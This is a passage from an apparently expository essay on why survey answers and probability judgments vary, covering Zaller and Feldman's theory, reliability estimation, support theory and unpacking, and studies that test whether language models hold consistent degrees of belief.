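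People's comments also tended to favour the side they chose. The correlation averaged about 0.7 when they commented after answering and 0.4 when they commented first. The lower figure is better evidence that considerations shape answers, because people who have already answered may be justifying themselves. Zaller and Feldman say that such correlations do not establish which caused which.

Their test of ambivalence has a similar problem. In the group that commented afterwards, people whose comments all favoured one side repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. People with evenly divided comments did so 50% to 59% of the time, which is about what the theory implies. There were only 7 to 11 of them on each issue, though. The measure also combined comments from both interviews, so someone who changed sides and defended each answer in turn would count as ambivalent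 because of the change.

Using comments from only one interview, Zaller and Feldman could hardly predict who would change their answer. They concluded that people are often unaware that their own views conflict. In May, one teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. This could happen because one idea keeps the others from coming to mind, as the theory suggests, or because people pick an answer first and then look for a reason.

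Experiments on question order provide a cleaner test. Zaller and Feldman cite work by Tourangeau and colleagues in which order affected only people who had mixed feelings about an issue and also considered it very important. Earlier questions moved these people's answers by an average of 19 percentage points, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending. This may help to explain why strong opinions gave so little protection in the experiments that Krosnick and Schuman reviewed, since a person can care a great deal about an issue and still have strong reasons on both sides.

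### Where the theory falls short

Among the least informed, the correlations between the May and June answers were lower for people who had to stop and think first (0.43 to 0.53) than for the other group (0.56 to 0.79). This contradicts the prediction that stopping to think would make answers more reliable by helping people recall more considerations. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because only the other group had an explicit option to say they had no interest in the issue. Among the least informed, 38% of that group gave no opinion, compared with 4% of those who had to think first, so the people in that group who did give an opinion probably had firmer views.

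Even the best-informed people gave answers that were no more stable overall after thinking, though their answers agreed more closely with their general ideology. Wilson and colleagues had found in other experiments that explaining an attitude makes it a worse predictor of behaviour, especially among people who know little about the subject. They suggested that explaining makes people think more of arguments and less of their feelings. If so, recalling more helps only when what people recall is representative of what they have in memory.

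The link between ambivalence and unstable answers is also less certain than the 1987 interviews suggest. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol describe the support for it as mixed in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*.

Some features of a question, such as the numbers printed on a scale or the choice between "forbid" and "allow", may change people's answers without changing which considerations they recall. Tourangeau and Rasinski's four steps can accommodate such effects, whereas Zaller and Feldman's axioms deal mainly with how people recall and combine considerations.

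The axioms also leave out verdicts people form in advance. A voter may update an impression of a politician with each piece of news, then forget the news but keep the impression. Zaller and Feldman accepted that a fuller theory would need to include this process. They doubted that people often form opinions on policies this way, because surveys ask about too many issues, most of them obscure, for people to keep a running verdict on each.

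John Zaller developed the theory in an influential 1992 book on public opinion. Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still defended the core of the theory but conceded that the book had overlooked opinions that polls measure badly and that political leaders cannot easily change. In 1963, for instance, President Kennedy believed that voters would punish him if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls showed no such deep commitment. If Kennedy was right, many Americans had an opinion that they would not have expressed when asked. Zaller also admitted that the theory did not fully explain the randomness in survey answers. Better-informed people do give steadier answers, as the theory predicts, but differences in information explain only part of the randomness, which suggests that some questions are hard for everyone.

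### Opinions that last

Some opinions seem too stable for people to be making them up each time they are asked. Kustov (2021) examined nine panels (surveys that interview the same people repeatedly) from the United States and Europe and found that attitudes to immigration were fairly stable. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which uses a statistical model to account for measurement error, reports surprisingly stable preferences in panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, including among people with little political sophistication. But Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, estimate that only about 20% to 40% of people hold stable views on many policy issues.

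*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined whether changes in people's answers last, using 183 questions asked between 2006 and 2014 in the General Social Survey, another large American survey. On most questions, fewer than 1% of people seemed to make a lasting change within two years. Views on abortion, gender roles and sexual morality were mostly settled by early adulthood, and people often reported them consistently. Many answers about race were so inconsistent that it was hard to call them settled.

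A lack of lasting change doesn't show that people have stored an answer, because, as Kiley (2021) points out in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, it is found both in people with firm opinions and in people who answer at random. Kiley therefore estimated the share of people with stable opinions separately for each of 544 questions, and concluded that every issue has some people with stable opinions and many whose answers vary. Dias cites evidence that some people keep even a steady opinion because it matches the position of their party's leaders, rather than because it reflects their own values.

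Whether people have an opinion before they are asked depends on the person and the issue. Someone who has long opposed abortion can recall that view. On many other issues, people seem to have reasons but not to reach a conclusion until an interviewer asks for one.

In Zaller and Feldman's theory, such people keep a pool of considerations between interviews rather than an answer. The person in the worked example says yes 36%, 65% or 84% of the time, depending on what an earlier question brings to mind, but the pool is 60% favourable throughout. Even the average of many answers would not equal 60%, because it also depends on how many considerations the person recalls each time. The average would still show which side the pool favours, as long as the interviews did not keep bringing up considerations on the other side. If the pool is evenly divided, the person has real reasons on both sides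 but no hidden yes or no for a better survey to find.

A language model might resemble such a person. Its trained weights stay the same from one prompt to the next and may contain material that supports conflicting answers, while the prompt affects which material the model uses. Its reported confidence could then vary even though its weights did not. This is only an analogy. In Zaller and Feldman's theory, chance affects which considerations a person recalls, whereas in a model it affects which tokens the software draws, and a researcher can remove it by setting the temperature to zero. Zaller and Feldman also tried to observe considerations separately from the answers those considerations were meant to explain. The analogy needs similar evidence about models, since anyone can describe a variable output as a sample from a hidden pool.

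## Can a stable attitude be recovered from unstable answers?

If someone's answers vary at random around a stable attitude, a researcher who collects enough of them should be able to estimate the attitude. The simplest model of survey answers assumes that

answer = attitude + error,

where the attitude lasts from one interview to the next, and the error is a random amount that differs each time and averages out to zero. Someone whose attitude is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 might answer 5 in one interview, 8 in another and 5 in a third.

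Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from stable differences between people rather than from error. It ranges from 0, when all the variance is error, to 1, when none of it is. If nobody's attitude changes and the errors in two interviews are unrelated, reliability equals the correlation between the two sets of answers.

### What a third interview adds

A correlation of 0.4 between answers given two years apart could mean that the answers contain a lot of error, or that many people changed their minds. A third interview helps separate these explanations because real changes build up over time, while an answer contains about as much error after four years as after two.

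Let r be the reliability of the question, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the correlations between people's attitudes in successive interviews, called stability. The correlations between their answers are then

c₁₂ = r·s₁₂, c₂₃ = r·s₂₃ and c₁₃ = r·s₁₂·s₂₃.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

r = c₁₂·c₂₃ / c₁₃.

Dividing c₁₂ by r then gives the stability between the first two interviews. So the same two-year correlation can have very different explanations, depending on the four-year correlation.

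| Correlation of answers, two years apart | Correlation of answers, four years apart | Reliability | Two-year stability of attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied this method to 265 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for facts, such as age and religion, and 0.66 for attitudes. On this estimate, about a third of the variance in answers to a typical attitude question is error.

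The method assumes that errors in different interviews are unrelated, that reliability stays the same, and that people's attitudes in the first interview affect those in the third only through the second. Facts that cannot change, such as a person's month of birth, provide a partial check, since their stability should be 1. Hout and Hastings found that stability was close to 1 for fixed facts about demography and religion. But the estimated reliability of a question about confidence in the executive branch was 10, which is impossible because reliability is a share and cannot exceed 1. The formula can produce such a high estimate when the first and third answers are almost uncorrelated. Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush between the second and third interviews, so many of the people who trusted the executive branch in 2010 were probably not those who had trusted it in 2006.

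### Vague questions or missing opinions?

Converse based his argument that many people have no real attitudes on interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960. Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes* that answers given two years apart correlated at 0.3 to 0.5, and that answers four years apart typically correlated just as strongly. With such correlations, the formula gives a reliability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 and a stability near 1. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) applied a closely related model to the same interviews and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions.

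But Converse's model, in which some people have fixed opinions and the rest answer as if tossing a coin, implies the same pattern of correlations. If 30% of people have fixed opinions, evenly split between yes and no, the correlation between any two interviews is 0.3, because the random answers add nothing to it. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.3 and a stability of 1, as if everyone had a permanent attitude and the question measured it poorly.

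Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by looking at whose answers contain the error, because vague questions should affect most people, whereas missing opinions should affect mainly people who pay little attention to politics. Achen therefore estimated the size of each person's error and tried to predict it from their other survey information. The error differed only slightly between different kinds of people. Estimates based on three answers are very rough, which makes such differences harder to detect, but Achen argued that even a large correction for this would not change the conclusion.

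Converse did not blame the questions for the unstable answers, since the researchers who wrote them had produced consistent measures of other things, and candidates for Congress gave answers that were much more consistent with one another than the public's were. Smith points out that the candidates often got differently worded questions, which weakens the comparison.

A 1978 experiment that Smith describes provides better evidence that some people answer without having an opinion. When asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% of people said "don't know", but 22.4% did so when the interviewer offered that option. This suggests that about 18% of people chose a position only because they weren't offered "don't know" as an answer. Some of them may still have leaned to one side, so the experiment does not show that all their answers were random.

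### Averaging many questions

Researchers can reduce error by asking several questions about the same subject and averaging the answers. Suppose that k questions all measure one attitude, each with reliability r. If the variance of a single answer is 1, the attitude accounts for r of it and error for 1 − r. Averaging leaves the variance from the attitude unchanged but divides the variance from error by k, provided that the errors are unrelated. The reliability of the average is therefore

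r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.4 and ten questions, this is 4 / 4.6, or about 0.87. Most of the gain comes from the first few questions. Four would give 0.73, and 25 would give only 0.94.

In 2008 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder used this argument to defend the view that most people have real policy preferences. They combined answers from the National Election Studies into scales for broad subjects, such as the government's role in the economy. The scales were much more stable over time than single questions, and their stability could approach that of party identification, which typically has a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between interviews. They also predicted votes for president much better than single questions did, again approaching party identification. The link to votes matters because a habit of answering questionnaires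 in a certain way could make a scale stable, but it probably wouldn't predict votes.

One of Freeder and colleagues' scales used 25 economic questions that the same people answered in 1992 and 1996. They divided these people into fifths by general political knowledge. In the middle fifth, the correlation between the two years was 0.38 for a single question and 0.70 for the whole scale. The corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.86 in the most knowledgeable fifth, and 0.22 and 0.52 in the least knowledgeable. If random error were the only problem and all the questions measured one attitude, the formula would give the whole scale a correlation of 0.96 for the most knowledgeable and 0.88 for the least. The actual correlation is fairly close to that prediction for the most knowledgeable but far below it for the least.

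### Who has stable scales?

Freeder and colleagues measured whether people knew which side each party or candidate was on, because they argue that general knowledge is a poor guide to who has stable opinions. A person counted as knowing this for an issue if, in both interviews, they placed the Democrat to the left of the Republican, or the equivalent British parties in the right order. On scales of four economic questions, the average correlation between interviews was 0.82 for people who did this on every issue and 0.34 for those who did it on none. In the American panel from 1972 to 1976, only 8% of people placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, and 35% did so on none.

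The difference also appears within the same person. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of issues where they knew the parties' or candidates' positions than on issues where they did not. Fixed traits, such as general attentiveness to surveys, cannot explain this. On most issues, with marijuana and abortion among the few exceptions, people who knew the positions had stable views only if they agreed with their own party or candidate.

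Adding questions hardly made the scales more stable for people who did not know the positions. Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in people's opinions rather than in their measurement. But averaging could also fail if these people had a separate attitude to each issue. Someone might firmly support government health insurance and firmly oppose higher taxes on the rich, without seeing any connection. If a group's attitudes to the k issues are unrelated, averaging divides both the variance from attitudes and the variance from error by k, so the reliability of the average stays at r however many issues the scale covers. For such people, a researcher would need to ask several questions about one policy, such as health insurance, instead of one question about each of several policies.

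Separate attitudes would not explain why people who did not know the positions gave less stable answers even to single questions. Wording alone can't explain the difference either, because everyone got the same wording, though a vague question may confuse people more if they rarely think about the subject. On balance, the evidence favours the view that many people's opinions are unsettled, but it probably understates how many have a settled view on a particular policy.

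### What averaging leaves behind

Even where averaging works, it does not explain what the error was. Zaller and Feldman therefore say that correcting for the error creates a "comfortable illusion" that people have fixed attitudes. They cite a man in a study by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild. He kept changing his mind about guaranteed incomes during a single conversation, because he thought most rich people were undeserving but was angry about people who claimed welfare and refused to work. A statistical correction would treat his changes of mind as error around a single position, even though he had strong reasons for both positions.

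Freeder and colleagues similarly note that averaging in their own scales reduces randomness from vague questions, whichever considerations come to mind, and not knowing where the parties stand. We can't tell from a steadier average which of these caused the instability. In Zaller and Feldman's theory, the average shows only which way a person's considerations lean, though that may be enough to help predict votes.

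Averaging also fails to remove a bias that all the questions share. If every answer equals the attitude plus a bias b plus random error, the average approaches the attitude plus b. In the 1948 poll, an interviewer who always asked about American reporters first would have found about 73% support for admitting communist reporters, however many people took part. Averaging the two orders with equal weight gives 55%, but it is not obvious that they should be weighted equally.

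Some biases differ between people, such as the tendency to agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads out. Suppose that real attitudes account for 30% of the variance in answers, this tendency for 10% and random error for 60%. If the tendency is permanent, three interviews will give a reliability of 0.4 and a stability of 1. Ten questions on which agreeing always favors the same side will give a reliability of 0.87, but a quarter of the stable variance will come from the tendency to agree. Researchers can cancel out the tendency by reversing half of the statements. Achen noted that a consistent liberal had to agree with one of Converse's civil rights statements and disagree with the other, yet answers to the two were strongly related after correction for error. The stability he found therefore probably did not come from a habit of agreeing.

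### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took a similar approach, testing whether one hidden number could account for a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a short profile of a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. The second used Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The third used survey experiments, and the model had to judge which of two conditions produced the higher average response.

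In three prompts, the model had to judge how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. It answered with a number between 0 and 1 in the first, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in the second, and one of five probability ranges in the third. In the other 13 prompts, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The model also had to give its reasoning first in every prompt, and the temperature was 1, so its answers could vary by chance.

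The hidden number, z, lies between 0 and 1 and represents the model's degree of belief about the case. For each yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(yes to j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z),

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). The number β_j is always positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely, and a larger β_j makes the change from no to yes sharper. The two outcomes are equally likely when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j, and this value of z is the decision's threshold.

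If the threshold is 0.2 and β_j is 4, the chance that the model recommends screening is 4% at z = 0.1 and 90% at z = 0.3. If β_j were 0.5 instead, the chance would rise from 40% to 57%, so the decision would depend only weakly on the belief. The stated probability varies randomly around z itself, which ties the scale of z to the numbers the model states.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α_j and β_j from one set of cases and tested predictions on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second hidden number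 made almost no difference, which is some evidence that one is enough for these prompts.

In a stricter test, the researchers used the same α and β for all types of decision prompt. They estimated both values with one prompt type or domain left out, then predicted the answers for the one they had left out. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the others.

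A single stated probability was often nearly as informative as all the other answers together. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of their combined predictive performance above chance. For example, if all the other answers together put 92% of pairs in the right order, the stated probability alone would have to order about 88% correctly to reach that level. By contrast, pollsters often need several questions to measure a person's attitude reliably. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary, consistent with the low agreement between formats that Ghosh and colleagues found in small models.

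### Equivalent decisions

Twelve of the decision prompts described four decisions in three equivalent ways. In one version, the model was instructed to say yes if the probability was at least a given threshold. In another, it was offered a bet that would gain g points if the event occurred and lose one point if it did not. In the third, the penalty for wrongly answering no was g times the penalty for wrongly answering yes. If the event has probability p, the bet gains gp − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/(g + 1). The penalty version has the same threshold. With g = 4, a model should therefore say yes above 20% in all three versions to maximise its expected score.

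The weaker models used different thresholds for different versions of the prompt. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent prompt. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models, whose thresholds were also closest to the instructions. Smolin and Wilder illustrate the comparison with Gemma 3 4B (a small open model from Google), Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They do not call the framing effects irrational, because caution about betting could explain the higher thresholds.

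A model can have large framing effects and still fit the equation well, because α_j can be different for every prompt. A model that needs a 40% probability to accept the bet but only 20% to recommend screening can still rank all the patients in the same order in both cases. The good fit would be evidence of a consistent ranking rather than a consistent probability. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that are not probabilities. The evidence for something like a probability is better for the strongest models, because their thresholds hardly depended on how the prompt described the decision.

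### From a good fit to a belief

The experiment is good evidence that one number usefully summarises how the most capable models respond to these prompts. Some philosophers think that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. For them, this result is strong evidence that the models have beliefs. Philosophers who think beliefs are internal states that cause behaviour will want to know what produces the pattern. Smolin and Wilder leave this dispute open, and say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

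The model may form a single estimate of the patient's risk and use it for every answer, or it may handle each prompt separately but use the same facts each time, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. The answers would rise and fall together either way, much as Converse's and Achen's models imply the same correlations for different reasons. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by looking for a shared estimate inside the model and changing it to see whether all 16 answers move.

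Smolin and Wilder also checked whether z contains the information it should. If a model's decisions depend on its belief, then once z is known, a decision should carry no further information about whether the patient has the disease. For the highly capable models, the average violation of this condition was below 5% on their relative measure. So z is a fairly complete summary of what the models used to make their decisions, but the result does not show whether they formed an estimate before answering.

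The 16 prompts also left out many of the changes that affect people's answers. They varied the decision and the response format but described each patient in the same words. None came after a related question or an irrelevant remark like the one about the phone battery. If the wording of a profile raised every answer about that patient, the method would count the increase as part of the model's belief. Repeating the experiment with several equivalent profiles of each patient would show how much of z depends on the wording.

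## Why does listing the ways an event could happen make it seem more likely?

"Death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" covers the same deaths as "death from a natural cause", but people tend to judge the longer description more probable. Listing some of the cases that a short description covers is called unpacking.

Judging the cases one at a time also raises their total probability. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, participants put the probability that an American dies of heart disease at 22%, of cancer at 18% and of other natural causes at 33%, a total of 73%. Other participants put the probability of death from any natural cause at 58%. Psychologists call it subadditivity when the probabilities people give to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give to the whole.

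### Doctors and their patients

Experts do this too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told all the doctors that the patient had only one condition and that their estimates should add up to 100%.

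With the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" 50% on average. With the long list, they gave those same possibilities a total of 69%. Since the probabilities had to add up to 100%, the diagnoses that appeared on both lists had to lose probability, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

In a second experiment, 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave hospital but die within a year, 55% that he would live between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%.

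A doctor might take the question as a hint that the outcome is realistic. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this explains much, partly because the physicians knew that other physicians were judging other outcomes. They also asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people overrated whatever they were asked about, this total should also have been well above 100%.

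In the same researchers' experiment on treatment, it is harder to rule out that participants took the list of possibilities as a hint. The researchers described a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache, and asked 148 medical students whether to order a brain scan. When the description named sinusitis as one possible diagnosis, 20% ordered the scan, compared with 32% when it named sinusitis and four more serious conditions. The students may have given those conditions more weight because they were listed, but they may also have reasoned that whoever wrote the case thought them plausible.

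These comparisons are between groups, but individual doctors also give inconsistent probabilities. In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision making*, 84 doctors estimated the probability of each possible diagnosis for a patient with chest pain, and 65% of them gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler explained such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events ("hypotheses" in the theory) rather than to the events themselves. If they are right, people violate the requirement to give a proposition the same credence however it is stated.

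Each hypothesis A has a support value, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The evidence may be a statistic, such as the local homicide rate, or an impression, such as how closely a student resembles the stereotype of an engineer. The hypothesis that the person is asked to judge is the focal hypothesis, and the one it competes with is the alternative hypothesis. If exactly one of them is true, the judged probability of A rather than B is

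P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If someone else judges B with A as the alternative, the denominator stays the same and the numerator becomes s(B). The two probabilities therefore add up to

(s(A) + s(B)) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1,

in line with the students' 99%.

The theory also assumes that unpacking a hypothesis usually increases its support and never reduces it. Unpacking the focal hypothesis therefore raises its probability. Unpacking the alternative increases only the denominator, so it lowers the probability of the focal hypothesis. The following invented support values show both effects.

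| Focal hypothesis (support) | Alternative hypothesis (support) | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| Natural cause (6) | Unnatural cause (4) | 60% |
| Heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause (8) | Unnatural cause (4) | 67% |
| Natural cause (6) | Accident, homicide or some other unnatural cause (6) | 50% |
| Heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause (8) | Accident, homicide or some other unnatural cause (6) | 57% |

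In each row, someone who judged the alternative instead would give it the rest of the 100%.

With more than two possibilities, the alternative is usually a vague "anything else". A physician who judges whether the heart patient will die in hospital compares that outcome with all the others lumped together. Let w be the share of their combined support that survives the lumping. If the four outcomes have equal support, each gets a probability of

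1 / (1 + 3w).

If no support is lost, w is 1, each of the four outcomes gets 25% and the total is 100%. If half the support is lost, each gets 40% and the total is 160%, close to the total the physicians in Tel Aviv gave. Brenner and Koehler (1999) point out in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that a general bias towards the focal hypothesis cannot produce this excess, because totals are typically close to 100% when people compare two specific possibilities.

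New evidence can increase support for every suspect in a murder, because it can make them all look worse. Probability doesn't work this way if only one of them did it, since evidence that makes one suspect more likely to be guilty must make the others less likely. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, predicted that when support for each suspect rises, the total of the judged probabilities rises too, because people with strong evidence for the focal hypothesis think less about the individual alternatives. They wrote this as w = 1 − b·s(A), where b is a positive constant.

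Suppose b is 0.1 and there are four hypotheses. If each has support of 2, then w is 0.8, each probability is 2 / (2 + 0.8 × 6), or 29%, and the total is 118%. If each has support of 5, then w is 0.5 and the total is 160%.

To test this, the researchers asked 115 people to estimate the probability that a student was majoring in each of four social sciences, based on one course the student had taken. The participants knew that every student majored in one of the four, and their instructions pointed out that giving one major 35% meant giving the others a combined 65%. Only seven participants gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which fit all four majors fairly well, than when it was physics or French literature, which fit none of them well.

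Anyone could make the formula fit by choosing the support values after seeing the judgments. So Koehler and colleagues had a separate group of 46 students rate how closely each course was related to each major, and used these ratings as the support values. The formula for w fitted the data well in this experiment and in four others. This is a better test than Zaller and Feldman had for considerations, because the raters had not made the judgments that their ratings were meant to explain.

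### The 1997 revision

The original theory assumed that a list has exactly as much support as its items have when people evaluate them separately. In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky allowed the list to have less. If A is a description that lists nothing, and A₁ and A₂ are the cases it covers, the revised assumption is

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

For example, "homicide" might have a support of 6 and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" a support of 8, while the two kinds of homicide might have supports of 5 each when people judge them separately. Listing the cases raises the support from 6 to 8, and judging them separately raises the total to 10.

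The experiments on causes of death and the heart patient both compared the short description with separate judgments, so they combined the two steps. To isolate the effect of the list, an experiment must have people judge the whole list as one event, and the evidence from such experiments is weaker. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted the effect in three of their own tests and found it in two.

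### Reminding and salience

A list may raise the probability people assign to an event because it reminds them of cases they would have overlooked. In one of the two successful tests, participants judged the probability that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Their estimates were higher when the question spelled this out as "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". Many people probably forget about hung juries unless someone mentions them.

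A list may also make cases more salient, so that people give more weight to possibilities they already had in mind. The heart patient is a good example, because no physician needs a reminder that a patient may live for another five years. The actress's case could involve both explanations, and Redelmeier and colleagues leave that open. But appendicitis is such a well-known cause of pain in the lower right abdomen that few of the doctors are likely to have forgotten it, so salience probably explains much of the effect.

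Reminding fits well with Zaller and Feldman's theory that an earlier question changes an answer by bringing a consideration to mind. In both cases, people draw on material they already had. The theory does not fully explain salience, because the person recalls the same cases and only their weight changes. Costello and Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), instead attribute subadditivity to random errors in recall.

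### Lists that make an event seem less likely

Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that listing examples can also lower a judgment of likelihood, which should not happen if every reminder adds support. They gave 162 students in Britain and the United States short descriptions of people, such as a happy eight-year-old called Sarah who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely certain things were to be true of them. One group judged how likely it was that Sarah "hates some types of pets". A second group judged whether she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", which names a typical example of a pet a child might hate. A third judged whether she hates "horses or some other types of pets", which names an atypical one.

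Across the items, the average judgment was 56.2 without an example, 57.3 with a typical one and 44.6 with an untypical one. The typical examples made no reliable difference, but the untypical ones lowered the judgment by almost 12 points. Such a drop is called superadditivity, the opposite of subadditivity.

Two more groups memorised a list of words that included the example, then judged the version of the question without it. Their averages were 55.1 and 55.0, about the same as with no example. So having an example in mind was not enough to change the judgment; the example had to be part of the question. This counts against the simplest version of the reminding explanation, at least for categories like these.

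Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues reported the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004). In one of their examples, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". Rottenstreich had helped to revise support theory.

They attribute this to people interpreting descriptions narrowly. Someone who hears "a disease" thinks of typical fatal diseases, such as cancer. Someone who hears the list thinks mainly of pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis instead of cancer. The judged probability falls if the listed cases have less support than the ones they replace, and rises if they have more. Listing typical examples changes the judgment little because people would have thought of them anyway.

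People may sometimes average support instead of adding it. If "Linda is a journalist" has a support of 8 and "Linda is a realtor" has a support of 2, adding gives "journalist or realtor" a support of 10, but averaging gives 5. In an experiment that Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite, people who had read that Linda was outspoken and socially conscious found "journalist" better supported than "journalist or realtor", as averaging would lead them to. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people may average when they judge by resemblance, as with Linda, and add when they think about frequencies or reasons, as with the hung jury.

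People who read "horses or some other types of pets" may also have thought the question was about large animals. If so, a lower probability would be reasonable, because they were answering a different question. To prevent this, the researchers stated the alternative in every version, such as "as opposed to loving all pets". This makes the misunderstanding less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The variety of the examples also affects judgments. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked some Italians how likely a businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month. For other participants, the listed cities were Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, varied examples led to higher probability judgments overall than similar ones, even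 though the researchers had matched the examples for typicality and support. In a pilot study, the average judgment for descriptions without examples fell between the two.

The evidence for narrow interpretation makes the effect of a description harder to predict, because a list can raise a probability judgment, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what people would have thought of without the list. This evidence still doesn't support the idea that people attach one probability to each event.

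### When two complements do not make 100%

Support theory's formula requires the probability of A rather than B and the probability of B rather than A to add up to 1, whatever the support values are. But in 1999, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz reported pairs of complementary judgments that added up to less than 1. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 1 and extended the theory to allow for them.

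Such totals are possible if people treat evidence differently depending on which hypothesis they are judging. Suppose that they multiply the support for the alternative by k, so that

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + k·s(B)).

If A and B have equal support and k is 1.5, each gets 40% and the total is 80%. If k is 0.5, each gets 67% and the total is 133%. The medical students' 99% is then the special case in which k is close to 1. This version fits more of the data, but it is harder to refute because it drops one of the original theory's most precise predictions, that the total is 100%.

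### Tests on language models

Direct tests of unpacking in language models are rare. Li, He and Li (2026) ran one on two systems in *Beyond Calibration*. The systems were TypeSafe's Jev, which answers a question about a text with a probability instead of words, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. The researchers used 160 short texts, each of which fit exactly one of three labels. For 100 of them, the label was whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

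For each label, they asked whether it was the right one, whether it was not the right one, and whether one of the other two was. The last two questions describe the same event, but only the last lists the ways it could happen. Support theory predicts that people will give the version with the list a higher probability, but neither system showed this effect.

The experiment barely tests reminding, because every prompt defined all three labels and stated that exactly one applied, so listing two of them added no new possibilities. It tests salience better, though for Qwen only through token probabilities, because the researchers didn't ask the model to state a probability for the questions with lists. To match the human experiments more closely, researchers could ask one set of model instances about "a natural cause" and another about a list of natural causes, with typical examples in some prompts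 and atypical ones in others.

Jev showed subadditivity when it judged the three labels separately. It gave each one 38% on average, so they added up to 114%. The people who judged students' majors also knew all the possibilities in advance and still gave totals above 100%. But Jev's answers match support theory only in part, because its probabilities for a label and its negation added up to 105% on average, and the theory predicts 100%.

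Qwen's probabilities depended on how the researchers measured them. Its token probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" added up to only 74% on average, and it rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. Its stated probabilities added up to 105% on average. A model can look superadditive by one measure and subadditive by another. Other models do better, and Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's complementary probabilities added up to almost exactly 100%.

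Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, studied complementary words instead of complementary events. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to translate expressions such as "likely" into numbers from 0 to 100. The human numbers are averages pooled from 20 earlier studies. The table gives the sum of the two numbers for each pair of opposites.

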